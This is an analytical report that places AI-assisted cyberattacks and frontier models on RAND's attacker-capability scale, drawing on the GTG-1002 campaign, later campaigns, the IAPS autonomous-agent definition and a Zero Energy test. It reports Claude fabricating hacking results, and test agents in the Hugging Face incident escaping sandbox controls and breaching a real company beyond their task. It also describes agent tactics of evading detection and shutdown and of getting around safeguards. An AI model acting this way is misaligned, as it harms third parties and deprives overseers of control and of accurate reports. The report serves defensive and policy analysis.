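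Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but that figure understates the human contribution because it leaves out building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and co-wrote the misuse study, called building the framework the hardest part of the system. People also had to check Claude's results, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work.

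### Which level does GTG-1002 show?

Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken "a team of about 10 folks". RAND's OC3 reference team also has ten people, but the matching team size is only weak evidence that Claude helped a few operators run an OC3 operation. RAND's team works for several months, and Klein did not say how long his would have needed. Klein's team would also have had about 30 targets.

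Ten people working for three to six months would put in 4,500 to 9,000 hours, or 150 to 300 hours per target. That is close to the 120 to 240 hours estimated earlier for an OC2 operation. If they needed only one month, each target would get about 50 hours, which is near the top of the OC1 range, although the people would be far more skilled than an OC1 attacker. The group probably put more effort into the organisations it got into. Still, each company on the list had to withstand only the attack on itself, which may have been no more than an OC2 operation.

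The group's tools are consistent with a fairly low capability level. It relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and the code it wrote itself mostly connected them to Claude. Some victims were large technology companies and government agencies, which presumably had good security, but Anthropic did not publish enough about their defences to show what level of attacker they should have stopped.

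The group may be capable of much more than this campaign. A state-sponsored group can draw on legal cover, intelligence and other teams, and Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 passed its access on to other teams for longer operations. So the group might be able to run OC4 operations, although the campaign as a whole resembled OC3 in labour and each attack may have been closer to OC2. RAND's scale classifies operations rather than groups or models like Claude, so the campaign's level depends on whether its 30 attacks count as one operation or as 30.

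### Similar campaigns by other groups

To help separate the tool's contribution from the group's, the table compares GTG-1002 with three later campaigns in which other people used similar tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the first two later campaigns. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes the third, based on findings by the security company CrowdStrike.

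| Campaign | People behind it | Organisations targeted | Known break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | About 30 | A handful |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | About 50 | At least 3 |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 |
| Vapor Panda | China-linked espionage group | More than 200 in 11 days | At least 9 |

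The lone hacktivist has the most known break-ins, which shows that one person can now run a campaign of a size that used to require a team. This person isn't necessarily the most capable attacker, because political parties and small media outlets are probably easier targets than foreign ministries. Anthropic concludes that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. It also notes that public frameworks now provide much of what GTG-1002 had to build, so later attackers could download the part that Klein considered hardest.

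These cases are still much weaker evidence of uplift than a controlled trial, since nobody knows what the hacktivist could have done without AI. The models had also improved since GTG-1002. Nobody knows what GTG-10007's operators could have done without AI either. They used Claude to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month, which looks like OC3 skill, but one of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing with another for an offensive hacking job.

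Vapor Panda combined an AI attack tool with access it already had. The group used ARTEX, a publicly available framework for attacking with AI agents, and ran it mostly on the Chinese model DeepSeek. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent login keys from a 2022 data export and another key that apparently came from a 2024 email leak. A novice could download the same framework but would not have those keys. Such prior access is one of the factors in RAND's levels.

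The FBI is more worried about novices. It warned in November 2026 that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Both concerns are reasonable. How many people can use ARTEX may matter most to a company that has left known flaws unpatched, while a ministry also has to worry about what a foreign agency stole from it years ago.

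Stolen AI accounts also make an attacker's budget harder to judge. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes thieves running up more than $100,000 of AI and computing charges in a day, and as much as $1 million before anyone stopped them. An attacker with almost no money could therefore run up computing charges equal to the full budget RAND assigns to an OC3 operation.

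### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents carried out an intrusion that nobody had ordered. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but while looking for solutions to the test, they got around the controls, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. There they gained administrator-level access to some systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

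The breach is evidence that success in tests can carry over to real targets. Nobody had designed Hugging Face's systems to be solvable, and its staff did not know they were part of a hacking test. But one incident cannot establish a success rate. The agents also had very large amounts of computing power and pooled their work, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. A criminal with a single copy of the same model might not have got nearly as far.

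The attack had no human sponsor to place on RAND's scale. OpenAI had supplied the computing power and infrastructure, but it did so to run a test. An analyst could still estimate how many people the same break-in would have required, but that estimate would cover only the technical work. It would not help a defender predict who might attack, because the levels also reflect what an attacker considers worth the cost and risk.

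The agents' behaviour made little sense by that standard. OpenAI found that many of them already had the answer they needed but kept attacking on the mistaken assumption that the grader required more. The further attacks did not improve their scores. A company that planned only for attackers who wanted its data or money would not have expected this behaviour.

OpenAI could read its agents' records, but it did not connect the agents to the breach until 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later investigated independently, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July.

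### How much of an attack investigators can see

Investigators usually have much less information about human attackers. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. If a gang uses Claude to scout a target and another company's model to break in, Anthropic may see only what looks like harmless research. Companies that investigate break-ins can examine the traces left on a victim's machines, but those traces often don't show whether AI helped. Many victims never report an attack. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement.

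It can also be hard to tell who the attackers are. Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind GTG-1002, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets and the operators' working hours, which were mostly nine to six on weekdays. He said he couldn't disclose all the evidence. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* says only that the group has a "likely China nexus". If Anthropic were wrong, there would be much less reason to think the group could run OC4 operations, though the estimate for the campaign itself would hardly change.

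Outsiders also could not check much of Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it included no technical traces that other defenders could search for. Anthropic said it had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done just as well. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how much of the ten-person workload Claude replaced.

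The most successful spying operations are missing from the record because nobody has discovered them. Suppose attackers use AI in 100 operations at OC2 and 100 at OC4, and investigators discover half of the first group but only 5% of the second. They would know of 50 OC2 operations and 5 OC4 operations, and might conclude that highly capable attackers rarely use AI. Some of the best evidence also depends on attackers being careless. Google learned of a system that wrote and launched exploits without human help because its operator had left a server exposed. Quieter attackers are less likely to appear in Google's data, which weakens its finding that current attack frameworks are fast but easy to notice.

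State agencies may be especially hard to observe. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could build something in-house. She suggested the group may have wanted to be seen. If so, GTG-1002 would be a poor guide to how agencies use AI when they want to stay hidden.

Developers will probably see a smaller share of attacks in future. Attackers have less reason to use hosted models once open-weight models work well enough at a similar cost, or once safeguards make hosted models too inconvenient. Some have already moved. Vapor Panda relied mainly on DeepSeek, and the system Google found combined hosted models with others running locally. If the number of AI-assisted attacks doubled while the share developers could see fell from 40% to 20%, the number of known cases would stay the same.

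## Which attacker level have analysts assigned to current models, and does it hold up?

Analysts have plenty of evidence for placing AI models on RAND's scale, but very few have published a placement. No government institute or AI developer appears to have assigned an OC level to any model released in 2026. Klein's estimate that the GTG-1002 campaign would have taken about ten people without AI is close to a placement, but headcount is only one part of an OC level. The most explicit use of the scale is a definition of AI agents that did not yet exist when it was published.

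### The OC3 threshold for autonomous agents

In March 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues. The paper defines a HACCA as an AI system that could run multi-stage hacking campaigns by itself, at a level comparable to today's top criminal groups or state-affiliated attackers. To qualify, a system must be able to run operations equivalent to at least OC3.

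They chose OC3 because operations at that level, such as the 2021 attack on the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline, can do strategic damage. They also expect states to want such agents for espionage and attacks on infrastructure. The threshold therefore marks the point where governments should worry, which may not match any natural break in what AI models can do.

A HACCA needs two sets of abilities. It has to attack well-defended networks in many stages, over weeks or longer, while staying hidden and keeping its access. It also has to keep itself running, which Ee and colleagues divide into five tactics:

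- setting up and maintaining the servers and software it runs on
- coordinating its own copies
- acquiring computing power and money
- avoiding detection and shutdown
- adapting and improving its abilities

This second set makes the definition stricter than RAND's OC3. If a person pays for the servers and restarts the agent when it crashes, the whole operation could reach OC3 even though the agent alone would not qualify as a HACCA.

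In early 2026, Ee and colleagues judged that no model met the definition, because models still struggled to plan over long periods, keep track of a changing situation and recover from errors. Their judgment puts the models of the time below OC3 when working alone, but doesn't settle whether they were at OC1 or OC2.

Parts of this judgement are already out of date. Help Net Security reported that on the hardened Zero Energy network, the two Astra models tested their own hypotheses and repaired their own tools. Recovering from errors is therefore much less of an obstacle in an attack that lasts a day or two. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also pooled their work, though nobody intended them to. But none of these cases shows a model hiding from an alert security team for weeks or paying for its own servers.

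### When an OC3 agent might arrive

To estimate an arrival date, Ee and colleagues assumed that a HACCA would need a time horizon of one working month, or 192 hours, at a 50% success rate. If *h* is the current horizon in hours, the number of doublings still needed is:

log₂(192 / h)

They applied this to two sets of measurements.

| Measurements | Horizon at the start | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Arrival |
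|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
| AISI's hacking tasks, about mid-2025 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 8 months | 7.2 | Spring 2030 |

Ee and colleagues call this a rough sketch, and two of its assumptions need correcting. AISI later estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which would move the second date up to spring 2028. A month of work is also too short for OC3, because each member of RAND's reference team works for several months, or roughly 450 to 900 hours. Reaching that from AISI's starting point takes 8.4 to 9.4 doublings, which at 4.7 months each puts the date in late 2028 or early 2029. The corrected date is still within the original range, but mostly by luck, because the first correction makes the date earlier and the second makes it later.

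The required success rate also makes a big difference. GPT-5.2, the model behind the METR figure, had a horizon of only 55 minutes at an 80% success rate. If the same ratio held for hacking, requiring 80% would add about 2.8 doublings, or 13 months at AISI's newer rate. Ee and colleagues note that some steps, such as copying out data unnoticed, may allow only one attempt. They also note that a HACCA becomes possible only when its slowest-improving ability is good enough, which in effect rates a system by its weakest ability.

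### Levels for single attack vectors

An appendix to the IAPS report links OC levels to individual attack vectors. For each vector, it estimates which attackers would probably succeed against an average technology company with only the most common security measures, and lists tests that could show whether an AI model has the ability. The last column below, which is not in the appendix, adds evidence from 2026 models.

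| Attack vector | Level | Suggested tests | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using exposed credentials | OC3 and above | AutoPenBench, Cybench, CVE-Bench | Partial: models that finished The Last Ones had to steal credentials |
| Exploiting reported but incompletely patched flaws | OC3 and above | CyberGym, CVE-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol and human researchers exploited the PHP flaw |
| Gaining higher privileges | OC3 and above | AutoPenBench, cyber ranges | Both Astra models gained administrator control on Zero Energy |
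| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | OC4 and above | CyberGym | Mythos Preview did both on FreeBSD |
| Keeping access over time | OC4 and above | Cyber ranges, competitions with live defenders | None |

On this table alone, Mythos Preview would rate OC4 for zero-days, although only a month before its release the report had put all existing models below OC3. The two judgements are compatible because the table rates single abilities, while the HACCA definition covers a whole campaign. But quoting only the zero-day row could give readers the impression that the model is as capable as an intelligence agency.

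The level assigned to the zero-day row is also debatable. RAND's advice for SL3 treats individual zero-days as within reach of OC3 attackers, and the introduction to the appendix's table also groups OC3 with the higher levels here. Moving the row down one level would lower the model's highest rating from OC4 to OC3.

The levels in the table also describe which attackers would probably succeed, not all those who might. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts thought even OC1 attackers could use exposed passwords, so a model's doing so does not show that it matches an OC3 gang.

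### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consultancy that works for defence and security agencies, publishes a ranking of AI models called the Cyber Weapon Index. It recommends that the United States develop AI for attack and defence much faster. The company could profit from that work, so its more dramatic conclusions deserve some caution.

The index is the average of two scores:

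CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

The Vulnerability Research Score (VRS) measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. The Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS) measures how far a model gets in an attack on a defended company network, with and without login details. Booz Allen checks the results against the network's logs, so a model can't get credit just by reporting success.

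Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranked Claude Mythos first among 18 models with a score of 80, compared with 49 for Grok-4.5. By late October, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the ranking to 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place.

The index doesn't assign an attacker level, and its scores don't imply one because they don't measure how many people, how much money or how much time a human operation would need to match a model's results. Averaging also hides differences that matter to a defender. Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 both scored 38 in the first ranking, but Muse Spark 1.1 scored only 20 for finding flaws and still took full control of the network at least once. Kimi K3 scored 38 on both measures and got no further than moving between machines. A gang that already had a way into a company would probably prefer Muse Spark 1.1, while one looking for new flaws would probably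 prefer Kimi K3.

The ranking also covers models without the supporting software that real attackers would use. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 13, yet Booz Allen reports that Claude Sonnet rivalled Claude Mythos when testers added software built for attacks. Some models in the October ranking also refused to carry out attacks, so a low position may reflect a model's safeguards more than its ability.

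### Placing GPT-6 Astra on RAND's scale

GPT-6 Astra's result on Zero Energy is a good example for showing how to assign an attacker level, because AISI published the cost, duration and starting conditions. All the levels in this table are inferences.

| Dimension | What the Zero Energy runs involved | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $429 at the median | OC1 |
| Time | 42.6 hours at the median | OC1 |
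| People replaced | Unknown; perhaps three specialists for a week | OC2, possibly OC3 |
| Expertise | New techniques and custom tools for hardened services | OC3 |
| Infrastructure | One attacking machine, which AISI supplied | OC1 |
| Prior access | A route to internal systems, but no login | OC3 |

A run clearly fits OC1's limits on money and time. It costs less than $1,000, even with two hours of supervision at $100 an hour, and two days is well within "several days".

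The number of people replaced is much harder to estimate, because nobody has timed human experts on this network. Three specialists working for a week would put in 120 hours, the bottom of the range estimated earlier for OC2, while OC3 starts at about 4,500 hours. To do 4,500 hours of work in 42.6 hours, Astra would have to work as fast as 106 people without breaks. GPT-5.5 solved one puzzle about 70 times as fast as AISI expected of a human expert, so that speed is conceivable, but one puzzle is poor evidence for a two-day attack.

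OC3 seems right for expertise because the work combined several specialisms, which is more typical of an experienced team than of one broadly capable person. There is little reason to assign a higher level, since Astra failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges when Irregular tested it on real software and hardware, and solved none in the top "Elite" category.

Infrastructure gets OC1 only because the test required almost none. A real attacker needs servers that can't be traced back to them. Ee and colleagues list the use of hijacked devices, chained together to disguise where an attack comes from, as one of the marks of advanced groups. Zero Energy provides no evidence about whether Astra could build such a chain.

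The prior access row is the strangest, because success at a harder task could lower its rating. On RAND's scale, the lowest level with any prior access is the OC3 insider. The misconfigured router gave Astra access to internal systems, so an attacker repeating the result elsewhere might need something like an insider's help. If Astra succeeded from the outside starting point that AISI plans to add, this row would fall from OC3 to OC1.

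The money and time rows have a similar problem. They describe what an attack uses up, while the expertise row describes what the attacker can do. A model that did the same job with less money or time would be more useful to criminals, but it would never get a higher rating on these rows.

### Access to a model without safeguards

AISI switched off Astra's cyber safeguards for the test, and RAND's scale doesn't account for how hard it is to get a model in that state. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 on average to get one answer from Astra (1 / 0.085) and between two and three from Sol (1 / 0.41). A two-day attack needs many answers in a row. An attacker could get them by finding one way around the safeguards that keeps working,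 but OpenAI also monitors accounts and might notice.

The attacker could instead try to steal the model's weights, which is the kind of attack RAND designed its levels to describe. If the developer protects the weights at SL3, only operations at OC4 or above could expect to succeed, so the theft might be the hardest part of a $429 attack.

This obstacle would largely disappear if someone released an equally capable open-weight model, which Haigh expects during 2027. But AISI cautions that the lag it measured between open and closed models does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, though, AISI may have slightly underestimated open models because it had not tuned its tests for them. Booz Allen has already tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that people can run on their own computers. It scored 70 for carrying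 out attacks, compared with 86 for the highest-scoring US model.

### Three rules and three answers

An analyst still has to combine the rows into a level, and the answer depends on the rule.

Setting the overall level by the lowest-rated dimension gives OC1. This rule makes sense when every dimension is essential, since an attack with strong exploits still fails if the police can trace the server. But a low price should not count as a weakness. If money and time are left out, the result is still OC1 because of infrastructure, which the test barely examined.

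Taking the highest dimension gives OC3, or OC4 if the analyst counts the theft of the weights. This rule suits a defender who would rather prepare too much than too little. But a single strong ability can determine the result, so a model that could only write exploits would get the same level as a complete criminal group.

Applying RAND's definitions means comparing the whole operation with a reference team, and so choosing the level that fits best. Astra's result therefore fits OC2 if one broadly capable professional, working for several weeks from the same starting point, could take over Zero Energy, and OC3 otherwise.

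The NCSC's reviewers did not find a complete route through the design, which weakly suggests OC3. AISI could get better evidence by hiring ten such professionals for three to six weeks each. At $100 an hour, this would cost $120,000 to $240,000. If all ten failed, AISI could be 95% confident that fewer than about 26% of similar professionals would succeed.

The three rules give a range from OC1 to OC3, with a best fit at OC2 or OC3. Even the best fit applies only to an attack on a small, unmonitored network using a model without safeguards.

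### One level or a profile

A single level is useful because a defender can act on it. RAND's security measures come in packages, and a company has to decide whether to implement SL2 or SL3. A government can also write a rule that requires SL4 protection for any model that reaches OC3. With a list of six ratings, neither would know which security level to choose or require.

Attackers can also buy what they lack, so the individual low ratings shouldn't be taken too seriously. Ee and colleagues describe brokers who break into companies and sell the access to other criminals. If a login cost $2,000 and servers cost $500, an attack like the one on Zero Energy would cost about $2,930, well within an OC2 budget. A single level can account for such purchases, but separate ratings for infrastructure and access make attackers look more limited than they are.

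The case for a profile is that AI can give attackers expertise without the other resources that used to come with it. A group of ten experienced hackers usually also has money and servers, so a single level describes it fairly well. Someone with $429 and an unrestricted copy of Astra may have OC3 expertise and hardly anything else. A hospital told only that its attackers have reached OC3 might spend money on screening staff for insider threats, which a hacking model barely affects, when it should be installing patches within hours.

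A profile by attack vector would be even more useful to the hospital, because most defences work against particular vectors. RAND's feasibility scores already take this form. Analysts can also update a profile one row at a time, so when AISI fixes the router and repeats the test, they will need to revisit only the affected rows.

The profile should come first, because readers can derive a level from it but can't reconstruct it from a level. The best rule for turning a profile into a level also depends on who is using it. For a bank with security staff on duty all night, a model's ability to avoid detection may limit the whole attack, so it makes sense to use the model's lowest rating among the abilities that matter. A clinic without any monitoring should give more weight to the model's technical skill. The two could reasonably assign different levels using the same published profile.

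### What others would need to check a placement

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. It lists frameworks that connect AI capabilities to security outcomes, and a common terminology, as work the field still has to do, but neither is among its ten most important priorities. Its co-authors include Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who led the work on RAND's original scale.

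Even without an agreed framework, analysts could make their placements checkable by stating:

- the model, the software around it, and whether its safeguards were on
- the number of attempts, including failed and interrupted ones, the token limit, and how the testers looked for cheating
- the starting position, the defences, and whether anyone could respond to an alarm
- the cost of a success, the date of the prices, and any human work that the figure leaves out
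- the human comparison, including who the people were and whether anyone timed them
- whether the level refers to the model alone, a person using it, or an increase in the number of attacks
- the rating on each dimension and the rule for combining them

Existing publications meet these requirements to very different degrees. Ee and colleagues give their starting horizons, doubling times and target, so anyone can redo their forecast when AISI publishes a new rate. Booz Allen says it repeated each test but doesn't say how many times, so readers can't tell how much a model's rank depends on chance. AISI's results on Zero Energy cover the attempts, costs and defences well but lack a timed human comparison, the evidence an analyst would most need to choose between OC2 and OC3.
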